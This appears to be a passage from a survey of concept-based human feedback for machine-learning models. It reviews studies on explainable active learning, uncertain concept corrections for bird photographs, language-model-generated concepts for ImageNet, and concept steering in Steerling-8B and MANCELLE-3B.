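Showing people an explanation can also affect the labels they give. Ghai and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, asked 36 people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the person's details. Another twelve also saw the model's prediction, which they accepted or rejected. The last twelve saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that influenced it most. Everyone answered 20 questions from a new model and 20 from one that had already learned from 200 labels.

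Compared with showing the prediction alone, the charts helped people who had done well on practice questions and hurt those who had done badly. Participants who knew little about the task became more likely to accept wrong predictions. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, a tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring is a particular problem for concept feedback because people have to see the model's explanation before they can correct it.

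The new model's accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points with explanations, 11.7 with predictions alone and 13.7 with neither. These differences were not significant, but with twelve people in each group, only a large difference would have been. Explanations increased reported mental load only among people who knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more closely. Explanations also reduced satisfaction among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. But they helped participants tell a poor model from a better one, as people who saw the charts trusted the new model less and the trained model more.

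The models learned only from the labels, so the experiment doesn't show what corrected explanations would have added. Comments on the explanations were optional. People wrote 258 in 480 trials, but about 45% of them contained too little information to use, leaving about three usable comments for every ten explanations. People most often wanted to change how much a feature counted.

Participants' ratings of the explanations may be more useful than their comments. Participants rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of incorrect ones. There was weak evidence that they did so even when they had mistakenly rejected a correct prediction, which suggests that a quick rating could help identify doubtful labels. But a rating doesn't show which feature is at fault, so it is a much weaker correction than a mask.

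### Uncertain answers about birds

In the earlier simulations with bird photographs, the corrected concept values came from a table. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) used judgements from 89 people instead. Each person judged all 28 groups of attributes for each of two photographs, which gave 4,984 judgements. For each group, they selected the values they considered plausible and gave each value a probability.

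Most people's probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well, but some were far off. The match also looks better than it is because it includes many easy zeros for rare values such as purple. People tended to give unlikely values too little probability and likely ones too much. Their most common answers were 0 and 100, which Collins and colleagues suspect they chose partly to save effort. The answer key described the typical bird of each species, so some apparent errors may have been accurate descriptions of an unusual photograph.

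When the researchers used these judgements as interventions, some changed a wrong species prediction to the right one and others did the reverse. The researchers had favoured photographs that the models usually misclassified, so the test was harder than average. Similarly, in simulations on chest x-rays and handwritten digits, models trained on definite concept values benefited much less from corrections when the person was unsure. Training on uncertain values made the models more robust, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

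Recording doubt in a simpler way has its own problems. The original annotators of the bird photographs could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use these labels, software has to turn a word like "probably" into a number, and the choice of number sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. The word also doesn't show which values the person is unsure between. Someone may be unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it isn't rounded. Probabilities for each value would show this, but according to Collins and colleagues, people take substantially longer to give them.

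### When a concept is easier to judge than an answer

One participant in a study by Raghavan and colleagues was better at judging words than whole articles. She had no background in finance and often confused articles about earnings with articles about acquisitions, but she found 14 of the 20 most useful words for the earnings topic, with five false alarms. She only had to recognize that a word such as "shares" would help separate the topics, not know which topic it indicated. In a simulation that used correct document labels in place of hers, her words raised learning speed from 0.10 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no faster than learning from randomly chosen documents.

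She is only one person, and the participants with little knowledge in the income experiment did worse when they saw explanations. It may matter that she judged words without seeing the model's assessment of them, while those participants saw its prediction and the explanation first. Asking people for their own view before showing them the explanation might therefore reduce anchoring, though it would take more time.

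In Zaidan and colleagues' study of film reviews, annotators agreed more on the label than on the reasons for it. They matched the true label for 92% to 97% of reviews, but only 40% to 80% of the phrases one annotator marked as evidence overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. Many of the remaining phrases were probably valid too, since other annotators had marked at least three quarters of each person's phrases. In a few cases, though, two people marked the same words as evidence for opposite labels, including a passage that began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". When nearly everyone can give the right label, a highlighted phrase can still give the model new information, but it is more open to dispute than the label.

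People also have to understand a concept in the sense the model uses it. The participant who rejected "ct" realized that it meant cents after reading some of the articles. Collins and colleagues' participants rarely chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it was the right colour for the bird. Showing a term in context, or next to example images, would prevent some of these errors. Zaidan and colleagues avoided the problem by letting people highlight any text and using software to identify the features in it.

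Even experts can't reliably correct a concept that isn't visible in the image. If a bird faces the camera, an experienced birdwatcher may recognize the species from its head and breast but can't see the colour of its back. In that case, they can correct the species more reliably than the back colour. Collins and colleagues argue that forcing people to sound certain about something they can't see may be worse than recording imperfect estimates of their doubt. A "not visible" button would take almost no time to use, and the software could then keep the model's prediction for that concept.

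## Supplying concepts and corrections at scale

Participants in Collins and colleagues' study judged 28 groups of attributes for two bird photographs, but a person couldn't do the same for a model with thousands of concepts and millions of training examples. Someone has to name the concepts, label the training data with them and correct the model's mistakes. These tasks grow at different rates. A new concept needs one name but may need a label on every training example, and corrections can continue for as long as people use the model.

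### Concepts proposed by a language model

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) automated the naming and labelling of concepts for image classifiers. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their program prompted a language model to list the class's important features, its broader categories and the things people commonly see around it. The program sent each prompt twice, for 6,000 queries in total. It then dropped long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to a class name, leaving 4,751 concepts.

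Labelling every concept by hand on 1.28 million training photographs would take about 6.1 billion judgements. Shi and colleagues instead used OWLv2, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a written phrase describes. For example, they searched a photograph of a goldfish only for the concepts on the goldfish list and recorded every other concept as absent.

Many of the concepts marked absent were actually present. In a check of 453 pairs of images and concepts, people confirmed 90.7% of the concepts that the detector had found. They also checked a sample of concepts that the detector had never searched for but the trained model had rated highly, and found 72.9% of them in the images. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such concepts as unknown during training. The detector also struggled with concepts other than objects. Given phrases such as "dog jumping to catch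 a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", it chose the right one in only 53.8% of 236 pairs, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o.

The list of concepts depends partly on chance. Five runs of the naming program on the same 100 classes produced lists with an average overlap of 0.48, where 1 means the lists are identical. A concept that someone wants to correct might therefore appear in one version of a model but not the next.

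In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out that an annotator may have to read a whole document to label one concept. They gave ChatGPT four human-chosen concepts for judging films, including acting and storyline, and asked for more, and its suggestions included the soundtrack. After seeing three human-labelled examples, ChatGPT also labelled each concept in a review as positive, negative or unknown, so people had to label only a small set of reviews. Because ChatGPT's labels contain errors, training blends examples it labelled with examples people labelled, which keeps the model from fitting either set too closely.

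### What the detector's labels gave away

Shi and colleagues' classifier compares two lists of concept values. One list, I, rates how visible each concept is in the photograph. The other, T, rates how strongly each concept goes with a class name. With negative values set to zero, the score for a class is

score = e^τ · (sum of the five largest products I_c · T_c) / (‖I‖ · ‖T‖)

where c is a concept and τ a learned constant. Only five concepts enter each score, so a person checking a prediction has five entries to read instead of 4,751.

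To test corrections on the 50,000 test photographs, the researchers slightly raised the value of every concept that the detector had labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edit corrected 41.08% of the mistakes and changed 2.67% of the predictions that had been right, for a net gain of 2,660 photographs. They also tried other edits, and repeated the test on the bird photographs:

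| Edit to the image's concept values | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Raise the labelled concepts slightly | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Raise them four times as much | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Replace all values with the labels | 49.4% | 58.6% |
| Set all unlabelled concepts to zero | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| Slightly raise randomly swapped concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |

The usual intervention in a concept bottleneck model is to replace the predicted concept values, but here that was very harmful. The detector misses many concepts that are present, and its yes-or-no labels don't record how strongly each concept appeared. The labels were good enough for small adjustments to the predicted values, but not for replacing them.

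Even the nudge probably relied on knowing each photograph's true class. For the training photographs, the detector searched only for concepts from the true class's list, and Shi and colleagues describe no other way of labelling the test photographs. If they used the same procedure there, every concept raised on a goldfish photograph came from the goldfish list. Another result supports this reading. When they removed all concepts outside the true class's list, without using any detections, accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, which is most of the gain from the intervention. The test with swapped concepts doesn't rule this out, because swapping destroys the information about the class as well as the meaning of the concepts.

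As with the arthritis grades, a person who knew the class could enter it directly. An experiment could show that concept corrections save effort only if the concept labels came from a person or program that didn't know the class.

Two smaller examples are closer to what a person might do. The classifier called one photograph a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph showed no sign. Setting that concept to zero for the class corrected the prediction. In other photographs, the classifier mistook barber chairs for barbershops. Shi and colleagues traced this partly to the language model that had supplied the associations, which scored "a customer" at 0.36 for "barbershop" and 0.31 for "barber chair". Giving both classes the same value corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 photographs but made two others wrong. Each edit changes what the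 model associates with a class, so it applies to every later photograph. The gain was small, but no one had to relabel any images.

### Corrections collected during training

Most experiments with masks collect them before training, so a person also marks regions the model would have ignored anyway. In *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance*, Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026) collect corrections while the model trains. An expert looks at the model's current explanations and marks points where they highlight something irrelevant. The program uses these points to approximate the evidence a full mask would have shown.

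With a simulated expert, this method matched or exceeded the performance and explanation quality of methods that had the complete masks, and it needed fewer interactions. Marking a point is also probably quicker than outlining a region. But a real expert would have to be available throughout training and read explanations that keep changing, and the number of interactions doesn't account for that reading. The method also depends more on faithful explanations than using a mask drawn in advance does, because the explanation determines where the expert looks.

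*Learning from Exemplary Explanations* (Hagos, 2023) reduces the marking in a different way, by having the model learn from two example images and their Grad-CAM maps. For global explanations like those Popordanoska and colleagues tested, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) suggests adding search tools and a way to zoom in on ambiguous regions.

Another model can replace the person, as the detector did in the ImageNet tests. This removes the human work but also most of the reason to prefer concept feedback, since a model can supply output labels just as well. A model that supplies corrections also passes on its mistakes, whether it corrects concepts or outputs. Shi and colleagues trained a version of their classifier on answers from CLIP, an existing model that matches images with text, instead of human class labels. It reached 74.7% on ImageNet, close to CLIP's own 75.3% but about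 seven points below the 81.9% that the classifier reached with human labels. On photographs of textures, where CLIP gets only 55.3% right, the version without human labels fell to 34.7%.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

A language model writes about almost anything, so a layer of named concepts has to cover far more than a list of bird attributes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. To build its set of concepts, the company used a language model to attach short tags to 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. Software sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent clusters. A language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.

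A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages. At ten seconds a passage, one person would need about 3,500 years without a break to label them all, even if they could remember all the concepts.

People checked only samples of the concepts. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and that they didn't in 17%. Annotators then compared names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. They rated the language model's names higher on average than names written by other people (3.98 versus 3.50 out of 5), though the sample was small.

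The labels were weaker than the names. On new passages, another language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where a 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. A label also applies to a whole passage and doesn't show which words express the concept. Training therefore combines the model's estimates k₁, k₂, … for the individual tokens into a probability that the concept occurs somewhere:

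P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined estimate that the concept is present in at least one of them is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A high estimate at any one token is enough to match the label, so nobody has to mark where the concept occurs.

The concept layer sits just before the step that chooses the next words. It replaces the model's internal activity h with a sum of three parts:

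h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is. û is the same sum for a larger set of unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of every possible word splits exactly into contributions from the individual concepts and the remainder. This breakdown is faithful by construction, but it covers only the last step and doesn't explain why a concept became active.

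To limit concept leakage, training at first always passes on the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones, and later does so half the time. This is a less strict version of the independent training that Koh and colleagues used.

### The cost in capability

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in training data and in how they generate text. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the layer. Adding it slightly changed how fast performance improved with computation, and they found no sign that the loss in performance grows with model size. The layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

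Making the explanation complete reduced performance more. In a smaller test model, removing the remainder ε forced every prediction through the concepts, but performance dropped enough that Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder. In Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. This figure doesn't separate the named concepts' share from the unnamed concepts' share.

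### Does editing a concept change the text?

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, a program adds the concept's direction to the model's activity while it writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts and compared it with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

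| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Concept added to the activity | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text, but prompting had the better combined score. Most of the difference in quality arose because the prompt improved the writing, probably by giving the model a definite subject. Steering lowered quality only from 1.11 to 0.97 compared with no steering. More seriously, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the program added them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such edits from the model's training. The scores predate a further stage of training that included practice with steering.

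Removing a concept can also have side effects. When the program subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, but unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely because they pointed in the opposite direction. The researchers changed the procedure so that it lowers only the scores of words that express the concept.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that this kind of control can replace thousands of safety training examples. In the procedure described in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a person looks up which concepts contributed to a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and then suppresses them in later outputs. If this works reliably, one decision could cover a very large number of outputs. But the test on 72 concepts had no fine-tuned model for comparison, so it can't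 show how many training examples an edit replaces. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* gives demonstrations of adding, suppressing and combining concepts, but these don't show how often an edit fails.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, report stronger steering with a model of 3 billion parameters, MANCELLE-3B. It receives concepts through a separate input that the text can't alter. They explain the purpose with a model that has learned from both Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source f from the text so far:

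P(next word | text) = Σ_f P(next word | text, f) · P(f | text)

A prompt can shift the last factor, the model's estimate of the source, but so can any later text. If a person sets f directly, that estimate drops out of the calculation. When nobody sets the concepts, the model predicts them for each new stretch of text, so a person needs to intervene only to change them.

MANCELLE-3B steered more strongly than Pythia, an open model of similar size, without losing fluency. It was only competitive with Qwen2.5-3B, which trained on more than 20 times as much text. A version with 400 million parameters also steered better than a model of the same size trained by the same recipe without the extra input, so the design probably helps.

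MANCELLE-3B has 844 controls, each with a written description, but the descriptions turned out to be a poor guide to what the controls do. For a new goal, a program can compare a person's one-sentence request with the descriptions and activate the closest matches. Settings chosen this way had a similarity of only 0.03 to settings fitted on labelled text, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Castillo and colleagues then trained a correction on other goals, which raised the similarity to 0.41. With the correction, a new goal needs one sentence instead of a new set of labelled texts, but someone still has to supply labelled texts for the goals used to train the correction. Similarity to the fitted settings is also only an indirect measure of how well the request changes the text.

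### Concepts missing from the list

A person can't correct a concept that the model's list leaves out. Sometimes the missing concept has a name, but the list is too general to include it. Shi and colleagues' classifier, which used a fixed list of 15,000 everyday concepts and had no training on bird photographs, identified 36.3% of the birds, while CLIP, which has no such list, identified 62.3%. The researchers suspect the list lacked the attributes that distinguish similar species. A birdwatcher could add these attributes, but the model would then need training on them.

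Correcting a model is harder when it relies on a pattern that people have no word for. More annotation doesn't help, because annotators can't label a pattern they can't identify. Steerling-8B leaves room for such patterns by learning about 101,000 unnamed concepts, three times the number of named ones. Each has its own direction, so a program can strengthen or suppress it just as it can a named concept. But a person who doesn't know what a concept means can't tell whether the model should use it, and can only change it and see what happens to the text.

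Unnamed concepts can also weaken control over the named ones. If both contain information about gender, for example, suppressing the named concept leaves the unnamed copy in place. Training penalizes only the simplest, linear form of this overlap. The measured overlap rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run.

The other approach is to learn new terms from the model. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that nobody had taught the model, including British spelling, typing errors, broken characters and a single concept for "you" in six languages. Once someone has described a concept like these, people can correct it like any other. But existing words could describe all of these examples once someone had noticed them. A new term for a less familiar pattern would be only as accurate as the examples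 used to define it, so a person using it to make a correction might suppress more or less than they intended.

Castillo and colleagues avoided unnamed controls by leaving out whatever they couldn't describe well. They started from 65,536 sparse autoencoder features of another model and kept 16,261, discarding those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret. They then grouped and selected from these to get 844 controls, which cover 7,208 features, or 11% of the original set. Every control therefore has a description, but each typically combines about five features, so a person can't adjust those features separately. The discarded features have no control, but the model can still learn the same patterns from its training text and use them when it writes.
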